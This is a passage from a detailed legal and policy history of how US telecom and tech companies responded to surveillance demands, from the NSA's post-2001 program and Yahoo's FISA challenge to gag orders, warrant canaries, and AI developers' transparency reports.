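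The encryption limit has held best, most likely because of how it is written. It depends on whether a company holds the key, which the company can prove, and CALEA gives no agency the power to adjust it. The FBI would need a new act of Congress to change it. The scope limit came with a clause that let the FCC extend the law, so the FBI had to persuade only the commission. The design limit has held less well than the encryption limit but better than the scope limit. The FBI never gained the power to dictate how a network works, but it won many of the features it wanted by calling them capabilities. It did have to argue for them in proceedings that its opponents could join and appeal, whereas Britain and Australia later adopted secret orders directed at individual companies.

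### Salt Typhoon and the cost of access

The 1992 coalition had warned that criminals might find and exploit any back door that carriers built for the FBI. Evidence bearing on this warning emerged in September 2024, when the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American communications companies. The FCC (2025) reported that at least eight companies were breached.

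That November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could learn from such information which of its agents the FBI was watching. The two agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through wiretap equipment or switched on wiretaps themselves. In a joint advisory in 2025, American and allied agencies said that known flaws in routers and similar devices were a common way in. The case is good evidence that surveillance data attracts spies, but weaker evidence that CALEA made the networks easier to break into.

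In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. Under the ruling, a carrier that neglected certain security practices could be breaking the law, according to the law firm TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The FCC also proposed detailed cybersecurity rules. In February, three trade associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reconsider.

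On 20 November 2025 the FCC, now with a Republican majority, voted 2–1 along party lines to revoke the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules (Bloomberg Law, *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon*, 2025). The commission said that the January ruling had misread CALEA, that the proposed rules would not have worked, and that carriers had strengthened their security after months of talks with its staff (FCC, 2025). The trade associations welcomed the decision, arguing that carriers needed "agility" to respond to threats (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025).

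Commissioner Anna Gomez wrote in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), that Salt Typhoon had shown "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix the weaknesses behind the attack. Her point is hard to dismiss, because outsiders can't easily check voluntary improvements and a company can drop them to save money. CALEA's fourth requirement obliges carriers to protect communications that police have no authority to intercept. But the FCC no longer reads the law as a general duty to secure the network, while carriers that fail to keep their networks tappable still face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

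## 2001 to 2008: phone companies, the NSA and retroactive immunity

CALEA required carriers to build networks that the government could tap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set the rules for tapping them to gather foreign intelligence, and it let a company help only with a court order or an official written certification. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some international calls and emails, and records of many more, without orders from the secret FISA court. The agency needed the companies' networks to do this, so it asked them for help.

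### How the NSA approached the companies

The fullest account is the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), a secret draft that became public in 2013 and identifies the companies only by letter. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Companies A and B contacted the NSA on their own initiative to ask what they could do. Company B had noticed odd calling patterns around the attacks and offered its call records. The NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company offer them to the FBI.

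After Bush signed the authorization, NSA staff met officials from companies A, B and C, whose networks together carried about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. The staff told them that taking part was voluntary. All three companies agreed and began collecting as soon as they heard that formal letters were on the way. The first letters are dated 16 October, more than a week after the NSA started receiving calls.

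By December 2006, the NSA had sent companies 147 letters requesting help, repeating the request each time Bush renewed the program. According to the letters, the president had authorized the help and the attorney general considered it lawful. But the NSA's director or a stand-in signed them, and under FISA the director was not one of the officials who could certify that a company needed no court order. On 24 January 2006, less than six weeks after the *New York Times* exposed the program, the attorney general first sent companies A, B and C certifications in the form the statute required. He certified that no court order "was or is required", which covered past help as well.

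Other companies worried about lawsuits. In October 2002 Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the program was legal. Its chief executive later agreed to help, but the company never took part because of the liability. In 2003 Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA dropped the company because the agency did not want anyone else to be told. Company C had been helping for 20 months when it asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an order to comply. In August 2003 it received a letter that called the request for its help lawful and directed it to comply.

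Even in a secret program, the fear of being sued kept Company F out and made Company C demand a better document. But Company C kept cooperating while it waited for that document.

### Qwest's refusal

*NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (USA Today, May 2006) reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had been giving the NSA the call records of tens of millions of Americans since soon after the September 11 attacks. Its unnamed sources said the companies were working under contract. Qwest, which provided local service to 14 million customers in the West and Northwest, had refused.

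AT&T told the newspaper it helped agencies only "in strict accordance with the law". Verizon said it fully complied with the law, and BellSouth said it gave out no confidential customer information "without proper legal authority". Within a week, BellSouth and Verizon denied giving the NSA call records in bulk. At the end of June, USA Today said it could not confirm that either company had a contract to provide them.

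The NSA inspector general's draft gives some support to BellSouth's denial. It states that the agency did not approach local carriers, because they would mainly have supplied domestic calls. But it also confirms that companies A and B sent the NSA records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, hourly or daily.

USA Today's sources said that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was troubled by the NSA's claim that the company needed no court order. Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its proposal to the FISA court. The NSA refused, one source said, because the court "might not agree with them". It also rejected the idea of a letter from the attorney general's office, although Company C later received one. NSA representatives told Qwest that it was the only holdout among the large companies, much as the Army had pressed ITT in 1945, and that refusing could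 endanger national security. They also suggested that a refusal might affect Qwest's chances of winning classified work. Nacchio resigned in June 2002, and his successor, Richard Notebaert, ended the talks in late 2004.

The lawyers had good reason to worry about fines. Section 222 of the Communications Act restricts what phone companies may reveal about whom their customers call and how often. The Federal Communications Commission could fine a company $130,000 a day for each violation, up to $1.325 million per violation, but it had no firm definition of a violation. If Qwest had handed over the records of one million customers, that could have counted as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1.325 million, or as one million violations, with a maximum of $1.325 trillion.

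Customers could also sue under the Stored Communications Act, with its minimum damages of $1,000 each:

1,000,000 customers × $1,000 = $1 billion

For all 14 million of Qwest's local customers, the total would have been $14 billion. These are upper estimates, since not everyone would sue. In 2009 a federal appeals court also held that only people who could prove some actual loss were entitled to the $1,000, but Qwest's lawyers could not have counted on that ruling in 2001.

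The same statutes applied to every other large phone company, so the law alone cannot explain why Qwest behaved differently. But the law did give Qwest's lawyers a reason to insist on a court order and a way to estimate the company's financial liability if it went ahead without one.

Qwest may also have been less firm than USA Today's sources remembered. According to the inspector general's draft, the NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Its chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel decided against helping after talks that continued into 2003. Qwest was the local phone company in Utah, so it is a plausible candidate for Company E, though the draft does not identify it.

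Nacchio later claimed, as part of his defense in a criminal case, that Qwest had lost government work because it refused the NSA. In April 2007 a federal jury in Denver convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling Qwest shares in the spring of 2001. According to Nacchio's account in court papers unsealed that October, the NSA made a request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, Qwest thought it illegal, and the agency then withheld a contract he was expecting. If this was true, he could argue that secret contracts had given him reason to be optimistic about Qwest when he sold the shares.

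The defense needed that early date, because a refusal after September 2001 could not have explained share sales in the spring. The inspector general's draft dates the program's first requests to October, so Nacchio may have been describing a different one. The jury never heard the claim, because the trial judge kept the classified evidence out. A federal appeals panel agreed with the judge in 2008, reasoning that an executive who trades on secret good news as well as secret bad news has broken the law twice. (The panel overturned the conviction because of a ruling on an expert witness, but the full court reinstated it in 2009.)

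No court therefore decided whether the NSA had punished Qwest. USA Today's sources support the claim that the agency hinted at consequences, but not the claim that Qwest lost a contract. If the NSA did steer work away from Qwest, it treated the company as the Pentagon treated Anthropic in 2026, except that the Pentagon acted openly.

### March 2004: the attorney general's missing signature

No law required the attorney general to sign the president's authorizations. But Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel at the time, later said it was important for the cooperating companies to know that the attorney general had approved the program. Both points come from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies.

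Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. Until May 2003 a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting it. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. The lawyers who took over found that Yoo had ignored a clause in FISA allowing 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declares war. The clause suggested that Congress had meant FISA to apply in wartime. The lawyers also found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing.

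In March 2004 Ashcroft was in intensive care, and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, was running the department. Comey refused to approve the program unless the White House changed it. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the new authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them about the legal concerns and pointed to Comey as the acting attorney general. Bush signed the authorization the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general.

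In its letters to the companies on 12 March, the NSA named the president's counsel as the official who had approved the program as legal. Any company that compared its letter with the previous one could have noticed the change. Yet companies A, B and C kept supplying phone calls to the NSA until January 2007, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

Opposition inside the government changed the program. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters, and each told Bush of his concerns on 12 March. Five days later Bush decided to end the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful. On 26 March the NSA stopped its bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who was communicating with whom, without the content). In July a FISA court order gave the agency essentially the same authority again, but limited which data links it could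 use and how many people could see the results.

After the *New York Times* story of December 2005, one phone company told the NSA that it would rather supply call records under a court order than at the president's request. This led to a FISA court order in May 2006. The NSA continued to receive essentially the same records, with stricter oversight, so the order protected the company much more than its customers.

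### How a certification ended the lawsuits

In January 2006 the EFF sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers, and dozens of similar suits followed. That July Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco refused to dismiss *Hepting v. AT&T*, although the government argued that the case would expose state secrets. Other suits against phone companies were then moved to Walker's court.

Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Two senators, Christopher Dodd and Russ Feingold, led an attempt to remove immunity from the bill, which the Senate rejected by 66 votes to 32. The Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) sets out the procedure, in section 802:

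1. The attorney general certifies to the court that at least one of five conditions holds. Three of them cover help given under a FISA court order, a written certification or a directive that a statute already allowed. The fourth covers help with the president's counterterrorism program between September 2001 and January 2007. The fifth is that the company did not give the alleged help at all.
2. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the certification and supporting papers in private.
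3. The judge must accept the certification unless substantial evidence does not support it, which is a lenient test.
4. The judge dismisses the suit without revealing which condition applied.

The fourth condition made the immunity retroactive. The company needed a written request from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency, indicating that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful", but the program itself did not have to be lawful. The Act did not specify who had to make that determination, so the NSA director's letters could qualify, even those sent after the Justice Department refused its approval in March 2004.

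Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed one public certification and one classified one, covering all the companies. In the public one, he stated that each company was entitled to protection on at least one of five grounds, one of which was that it had not provided the alleged assistance. Walker dismissed the suits in 2009, and the customers in 33 of them appealed.

The customers argued that section 802 let the attorney general partly repeal the surveillance laws case by case, much like the line-item veto that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1998. The court disagreed because section 802 left those laws as Congress had written them and only gave the companies a new defense. The customers also said that Mukasey was biased because he had publicly supported immunity. The court replied that Congress had made the decision on immunity and that officials may hold views on policy. It upheld the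 section on 29 December 2011.

The court also relied on the fact that customers could still sue the government. On the same day, it revived such a suit, *Jewel v. NSA*, which Walker had dismissed in 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*). But the case ended without a ruling on whether the program was legal when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. In two other suits against the government, trial judges ruled in 2006 and 2010 that warrantless surveillance under the program was unlawful. Appeals courts threw out both rulings without deciding that question, the first because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had monitored them, and the second because the government was immune from the suit.

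### Was immunity a good idea?

The Senate Intelligence Committee argued that private companies should not bear the burden of a dispute over the legality of government surveillance. Supporters of immunity said the companies had acted in good faith, during an emergency, on written assurances from senior officials. The committee warned that companies facing lawsuits over surveillance "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests", and it considered the possible loss of intelligence unacceptable.

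Existing law already protected a company that had received a valid order or certification. But the government treated whether any particular company had helped as a state secret, so a company with a valid document could not show it to a judge. This was unfair to the company, whether or not the program was justified.

The main objection to retroactive immunity is that it takes away a company's reason to refuse. The inspector general's draft supports this, because concern about liability kept Company F from taking part and led Company C to ask for a directive. To avoid that liability, Qwest had resisted pressure from the NSA, and Congress then removed it for the companies that had agreed to cooperate.

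Both sides agree that lawsuits make companies reluctant to help, but they disagree on whether that reluctance is useful. It is useful if companies mainly resist requests that have no legal basis. Congress could have solved the problem of evidence by letting judges examine the companies' papers in secret and decide whether those papers met the legal standard in force at the time. The first three conditions in section 802 came close to that. The fourth went much further, because it excused companies whose papers had not met the standard. It covered only a period that had already ended, which limits the damage, but it still gives companies a precedent for immunity.

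### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo faced a government order from the start, issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Congress passed in August 2007. The act let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct communications companies to help with surveillance of people reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a court order for each target. Yahoo wrote on 8 November that it would not comply unless a court ordered it to, and the government asked the FISA court for such an order on 21 November.

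Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. As Lawfare's account of the appeal explains, the company argued first that the government needed a warrant when the surveillance reached Americans, and second that this surveillance was unreasonable even if foreign intelligence was an exception to the warrant rule.

Yahoo had to argue without seeing much of the case against it. The government filed its targeting procedures secretly, then changed them during the case. Judge Reggie Walton complained that it had "inexplicably modified and added to" them without properly telling the court, according to *The Shell Game the Government Played During Yahoo's Protect America Act Challenge* (2016), a post on the national security blog emptywheel. Yahoo's law firm, ZwillGen, later wrote that the company also could not use a secret January 2008 ruling on those procedures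 to show how targeting errors might affect real people.

Walton ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers could not read the decision until 29 April, and even then could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer the same day, according to their account in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*.

Four days later the government asked for fines, to begin if Yahoo still had not complied within 24 hours of losing its request to delay the order. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* proposed at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The first week would have cost $1.75 million, and the total after *n* weeks would have been:

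$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

The fines would have reached about $7.2 billion after 12 weeks, which NZ Herald noted was Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. The appeals court took 15 weeks to rule, by which time Yahoo would have owed about $57 billion. The Justice Department later defended the motion as a way to enforce a lawful court order after Yahoo had argued its case and lost. Contempt fines do serve that purpose, but fines on this scale would have made it impossible for Yahoo to hold out during its appeal. On 9 May the court refused to delay the order, and Yahoo began to comply while it appealed, as Timberg (2014) reported in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data*.

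On appeal, the government argued that Yahoo had no right to raise its customers' constitutional rights. Judge Morris Arnold asked how a secret order could hurt Yahoo if its customers did not know about it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review accepted that Yahoo could bring the challenge, but rejected it on 22 August 2008. Nobody asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to a statement the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Justice released with the court papers in 2014.

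Yahoo's challenge won its customers a delay of about six months. It also set a precedent that companies may defend their users' rights in the FISA court, which matters because users seldom know there is anything to contest. But Yahoo's loss helped the government. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, the ABA Journal reported in *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo became one of the first companies to supply data to PRISM, the NSA program that collects data from American internet companies, according to The Washington Post.

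In its 2014 statement, the government also pointed out that the FISA Amendments Act contains many of the safeguards that the appeals court had relied on. The Act became law six weeks before the court's decision, so the decision cannot have been the source of those safeguards.

A company is in a stronger position to refuse when officials have no court order and doubt that they could get one. Qwest held out for about three years against a request that the NSA did not want to put before a court, and it never faced a contempt fine. Yahoo held out for six months, even though it had better-developed legal arguments and a judge to hear them.

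### Directives under section 702

Section 702 of FISA, which the 2008 Act created, replaced the temporary law that Yahoo had fought. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the categories of foreign intelligence they want to collect, for up to a year at a time. The FISA court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data, but does not approve each target. Targets must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, although the NSA also collects their messages to and from Americans.

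The two officials can then send a company a written directive. The company must immediately provide the help they need, keep the surveillance secret and accept payment at the usual rate. Nobody can sue it for complying. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can receive a directive.

A company that objects can ask the FISA court to change or cancel the directive. The judge has five days to throw out a frivolous challenge and normally 30 days to decide a serious one. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and disobeying the court's order is contempt. Either side can appeal to the Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

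This is a clear improvement on the letters of 2001. The company receives a document with legal force, a court has examined the rules behind it, and immunity depends on following it. A company can safely insist on seeing a directive before it helps. Once it has one, though, the law gives it little reason to object. The government pays companies that comply, and their customers cannot sue them. A company that goes to court has to pay its own lawyers and argue about targets it may not be allowed to see, on behalf of customers who will probably never find out.

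## 2004 to 2026: gag orders, transparency reports and warrant canaries

A company that receives a section 702 directive must keep it secret, and American law lets officials demand silence about many other requests for data. A *gag order* is a legal ban on revealing that the government has made a demand, and it weakens every other protection a company has. Legislators have no reason to fix a statute if nobody may tell them how officials use it. The company cannot ask its users for support, warn investors about a possible fine, or ask a competitor whether it received the same demand. Yahoo fought its case in 2007 and 2008 under these conditions.

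Some secrecy is justified, since a suspect who hears about a subpoena may flee or destroy evidence. Most disputes since 2004 have been about how long a gag may last and who has to justify it.

### National security letters

The FBI can issue a *national security letter* without asking a judge. According to *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a letter can demand a customer's identity and billing or transaction records, but not the content of messages. The records must be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. The FBI can add a gag if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

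In 2004 the gag order was automatic and had no end date. Early that year Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small New York internet provider, received a letter that barred him from telling anyone about it. He sued as "John Doe" with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and a federal judge ruled in September that the law was unconstitutional.

Congress amended the law in 2006, before the appeal was over. Recipients could consult a lawyer and ask a judge to lift the gag, but the judge had to accept a senior official's certification of harm unless it was made in bad faith. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down that rule. It also held that if a recipient objected to a gag, the government had to go to court and show good reason to expect harm. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote a similar procedure into the statute and gave the government 30 days to apply for a court order.

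This change matters because few companies will pay for a lawsuit just to talk about a letter, while sending an objection costs almost nothing. But if the company doesn't object, the gag stays in place without a judge reviewing it.

Merrill himself benefited slowly. The FBI dropped its demand for the records in 2006 but kept him under the gag order, so he could not tell Congress about his experience while it was debating the amendments. He first identified himself publicly in 2010 and could not reveal the whole letter until late 2015, more than 11 years after he received it.

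### Lavabit

Lavabit was an email service with about 400,000 users, owned and run by Ladar Levison. It encrypted its paying customers' stored mail so that, in theory, only they could read it. It also encrypted traffic between its servers and all its users with only five key pairs, so anyone holding the private keys could read all of that traffic or impersonate the server. *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014) describes what happened when the FBI wanted data on one user, later confirmed to be Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had just leaked NSA documents.

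On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to help the FBI install a device that would record who the user wrote to and when, but not the content of the messages. Levison told agents that day that he would not defeat his own system. The government immediately got a second order, which required unencrypted data under threat of criminal contempt.

Levison delayed the FBI for about two weeks. On 13 July he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or from time to time as his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check the data he provided.

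On 16 July the government got a warrant for the encryption keys. Levison, appearing in court without a lawyer, agreed to let the FBI install its device, but the device collected only unreadable data without the keys. His new lawyers challenged the warrant as too broad and too burdensome. The judge rejected the challenge on 1 August, reasoning that the government would not collect other users' data even though the keys would let it.

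The next day Levison handed over the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge fined him $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison gave up the keys in usable form, then shut Lavabit down. He posted a statement that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but did not give the specific reasons for the shutdown.

On appeal, Levison's lawyers raised the main question of whether a duty to assist with a surveillance device lets the government take keys that expose every customer. The statute required "all information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install the device, a phrase Congress had also used in its 1970 wiretap amendment. The lawyers argued that this meant help attaching the device, and that Congress would not have used such general words to grant such a broad power.

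The Fourth Circuit did not decide the question, because nobody had made the argument to the trial judge. Levison had objected in one sentence that the keys would compromise all his customers' communications, and Lavabit had later conceded that the government was entitled to the information it wanted. The judges also declined to review the warrant, because Lavabit had also violated the June orders, which was enough to uphold the contempt finding. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* found little in the opinion to suggest how the court would have ruled on the keys.

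Levison caused some of his own trouble by stalling and by going to court without a lawyer. But secrecy made it worse. The ACLU and the EFF, which knew this area of law well, filed briefs only on appeal, when it was too late to raise a new argument.

### How a warrant canary works

A *warrant canary* is a published statement that a company has received no secret order. The company repeats it regularly, for example in a quarterly report. If an order arrives, the company leaves the statement out of the next report, and attentive readers can guess why.

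Warrant canaries rest on the theory that the First Amendment lets the government compel silence in some circumstances but not a lie. To keep a canary published after an order arrives, a court would have to force the company to make a false statement. American courts have been hostile to compelled speech since 1943, when the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag.

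The theory is weak because a company can disclose something without stating it. The law on national security letters forbids recipients to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought records. If a company sets up a signal in advance and then uses it, a judge could decide that the signal is a disclosure. The court could then punish the company without ever having ordered it to lie. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that a "high-school trick" would fool judges, though he conceded that canaries seemed to be working (Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*).

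No court had addressed the legality of warrant canaries when a group of organizations launched the monitoring site Canary Watch in 2015, according to beSpacific. No court appears to have squarely upheld a canary since.

In 2015, Australia banned warrant canaries for only one kind of warrant, which police and intelligence agencies need to search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The law made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to disclose either the existence or the non-existence of such a warrant. A company therefore can't publish a canary about these warrants even when it is true, and the government never has to ask for a false one. Congress would have more trouble passing such a ban because of the First Amendment, which has no equivalent in Australia's constitution.

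### Apple, Reddit and Canary Watch

Apple's first report on government requests, in November 2013, included a canary stating that the company had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the FISA court had used to authorize the bulk collection of call records. The statement was missing from Apple's reports in 2014. Apple might have received an order, but the Justice Department had changed its reporting rules in January 2014, and the company may simply have adopted the new format.

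Reddit's case was clearer. Early in 2015 the discussion site reported that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. It dropped the statement from its next report, in March 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Schneier concluded that Reddit had received a national security letter, although the statement had covered other secret demands too. He also pointed out that readers could do little with the news, because they did not know whether the demand affected one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it.

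Canary Watch was partly the work of the Calyx Institute, a nonprofit that Merrill had founded. It began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. EFF described the project in its closing announcement as a success that had run its course, but the problems it reported from that year seem more like reasons to distrust canaries. Companies posted them late, moved them to new addresses or changed their wording slightly. Some canaries disappeared and came back unchanged. These irregularities caused many false alarms.

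Even a company's explanation may not settle what the removal of a canary meant. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones, called the removal of its canary a "business decision" and denied receiving a warrant for user data. Sophos noted that Silent Circle could still have received a warrant for something else. When the storage company SpiderOak dropped its canary in August 2018, it said it had only changed the statement. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that the company was either hiding a demand or had misunderstood what a canary was, and nobody outside the company could tell which.

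### Reporting in bands

Congress has also provided a lawful way to publish some of this information. Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of national security demands a company received as classified. After Snowden's leaks and requests from technology companies, it began to allow approximate figures. The USA FREEDOM Act then gave companies under a gag four options:

| How often | What the company may report | Width of each band | Lowest band |
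|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data, with some further detail | 1,000 | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three categories without that detail | 500 | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | One total for all national security demands | 250 | 0–249 |
| Once a year | One total for all national security demands | 100 | 0–99 |

The lowest band always includes zero, so a company cannot use it as a warrant canary for one type of order. For example, a company that has received three national security letters and no FISA orders is not allowed to reveal that it has had no FISA orders.

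But the rule applies only to companies already under a gag, so one that has never received a demand can still report an exact zero. Pinterest did this until 2015, when its figure changed from 0 to 0–249. EFF took this as a strong sign that a demand had arrived. A company can avoid this hint by reporting the band before it has to.

A warrant canary can reveal that a company has received its first secret demand, but it carries some legal risk and reveals nothing about later demands. Reporting demands in bands carries no legal risk, but most bands are so wide that a small company could report the same one for years while the demands it received multiplied.

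Twitter wanted to publish more, so in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with the exact number of demands it received in the second half of 2013, including any zeros, and with narrower bands such as 1–24. The FBI replied that these details were classified. Twitter could tell users that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but not give the figures behind that phrase. It sued in October.

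The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter in March 2023. Judges Bress and VanDyke agreed that the ban had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, because it restricted speech based on its content. The government met that test by arguing that detailed figures would show foreign adversaries which services it was watching and which were safer to use. The majority relied mainly on secret evidence that Twitter's lawyer could not see, although he had passed a background check for access to classified material. VanDyke thought the public evidence was enough.

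Twitter also argued that the government should have to go to court promptly whenever it wanted to suppress a report, as the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965. The judges replied that those rules applied to censorship of people's own speech, and that Twitter had learned this information from the government in confidence. EFF objected that blocking such figures before publication is a prior restraint, which courts have long treated with the greatest suspicion.

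The argument about adversaries is reasonable for recent figures, but Twitter's were more than nine years old when the court ruled. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, so the Ninth Circuit decision stands. The decision is also the closest thing to a ruling on warrant canaries, and it is discouraging for companies that use them, because one of the statements Twitter could not publish was a truthful report that a count was zero.

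### Gag orders in 2025 and 2026

Gags are also common in ordinary criminal investigations. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a company from telling a customer about a subpoena or warrant if there is "reason to believe" that telling them would cause one of five harms, such as flight, destruction of evidence or serious damage to an investigation. The Act sets no limit on how long a gag can last.

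Fighting a gag order can be expensive. In 2023 Twitter objected to one that came with a search warrant from Jack Smith's office for Donald Trump's account, and wanted a ruling before handing over the data. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld the gag order and a $350,000 fine for the delay.

X, formerly Twitter, had more success in July 2025, when the D.C. Circuit struck down a gag order covering subpoenas that the government had not yet issued. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court ruled that a judge must find that disclosure would cause harm, and cannot sign a blanket order that leaves the decision to prosecutors.

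In February 2026 the same court made it harder to check whether judges follow this rule. *In re: Application of the United States* (Rogers 2026) concerns a 2017 subpoena to Google for the records of Jason Foster, then chief investigative counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Judges imposed a gag order on Google and renewed it year after year, so Foster did not learn of the subpoena until October 2023. An oversight group he had founded asked to see how prosecutors had justified the gag orders. The court held that most of the prosecutors' applications could stay sealed because they concerned a grand jury, even if the investigation was over. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* observes that, taken together, the two rulings mean courts may demand a stricter process that the public never sees.

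A bill called the NDO Fairness Act would rewrite this part of the U.S. Code. It would limit most gags to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each, and require a judge to find in writing that disclosure was likely to cause harm. A company that challenged a gag would get an automatic 72-hour pause before it had to hand over the data. When the gag ended, the government would have to notify the customer within five business days. Representative Jamie Raskin told the House that the Justice Department already limits gags to three years, but only under a policy it can ignore.

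The House passed the NDO Fairness Act unanimously on 31 August 2026, according to *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (Rep. Fitzgerald's office, 2026). It had passed the bill twice before, but the Senate did not pass it either time. The new version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 September (FastDemocracy, *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*). It would not change the rules for national security letters or FISA orders.

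Some companies stay quiet when they could speak. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has sent hundreds of subpoenas to companies such as Google, Meta and Reddit. In a handful of known cases, large social media companies privately resisted subpoenas meant to identify anonymous critics of the agency or people tracking its activities. Trujillo (2026), in *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas*, argues that companies should announce that they will wait for a court order, and should sue on their users' behalf, which would also discourage further subpoenas. He suspects that they stay quiet to avoid angering the administration, a fear that a ban on gag orders would not remove.

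Companies can still get some government demands narrowed in court. In November 2026 LinkedIn persuaded the Fourth Circuit that an order for journalists' records in a leak investigation was far too broad. The order covered 18 months and would have exposed every confidential source the journalists had contacted on the site (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). The judges told the lower court to narrow the order but refused to cancel it.

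### What AI developers report

People tell chatbots about their health, work and legal problems, so AI developers now hold records that investigators want. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. Where a company reports how many requests led to disclosure, the table gives that number in parentheses.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
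|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many. AT&T still receives far more, at 1,000 or more a day. Anthropic provided data in a smaller share of cases than OpenAI did, but it received only 22 requests, too few to show that it resists harder. Anthropic promises to notify affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

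OpenAI reported receiving 0–249 national security demands in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports annually after a one-year delay, reported 0–99 for 2024. Neither report contains a warrant canary and both ranges include zero, so readers cannot tell whether either company has ever received such a demand.

These reports also cover only demands for data, with no category for a request to change a model or to drop a limit on how an agency may use one. The public knows about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because both sides talked about it. If officials ever used a secret FISA order to demand a change to a model, the company could report the order only as part of a total given as a range.

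## 2014 to 2016: Apple, the FBI and what Congress had not authorized

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of one of its phones. Because the demand was public, Apple could find allies and argue its case openly, unlike Lavabit. Less than two weeks later, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock a different phone, because Congress had never authorized such an order. Neither case reached an appeals court.

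### Why the FBI could not simply guess the passcode

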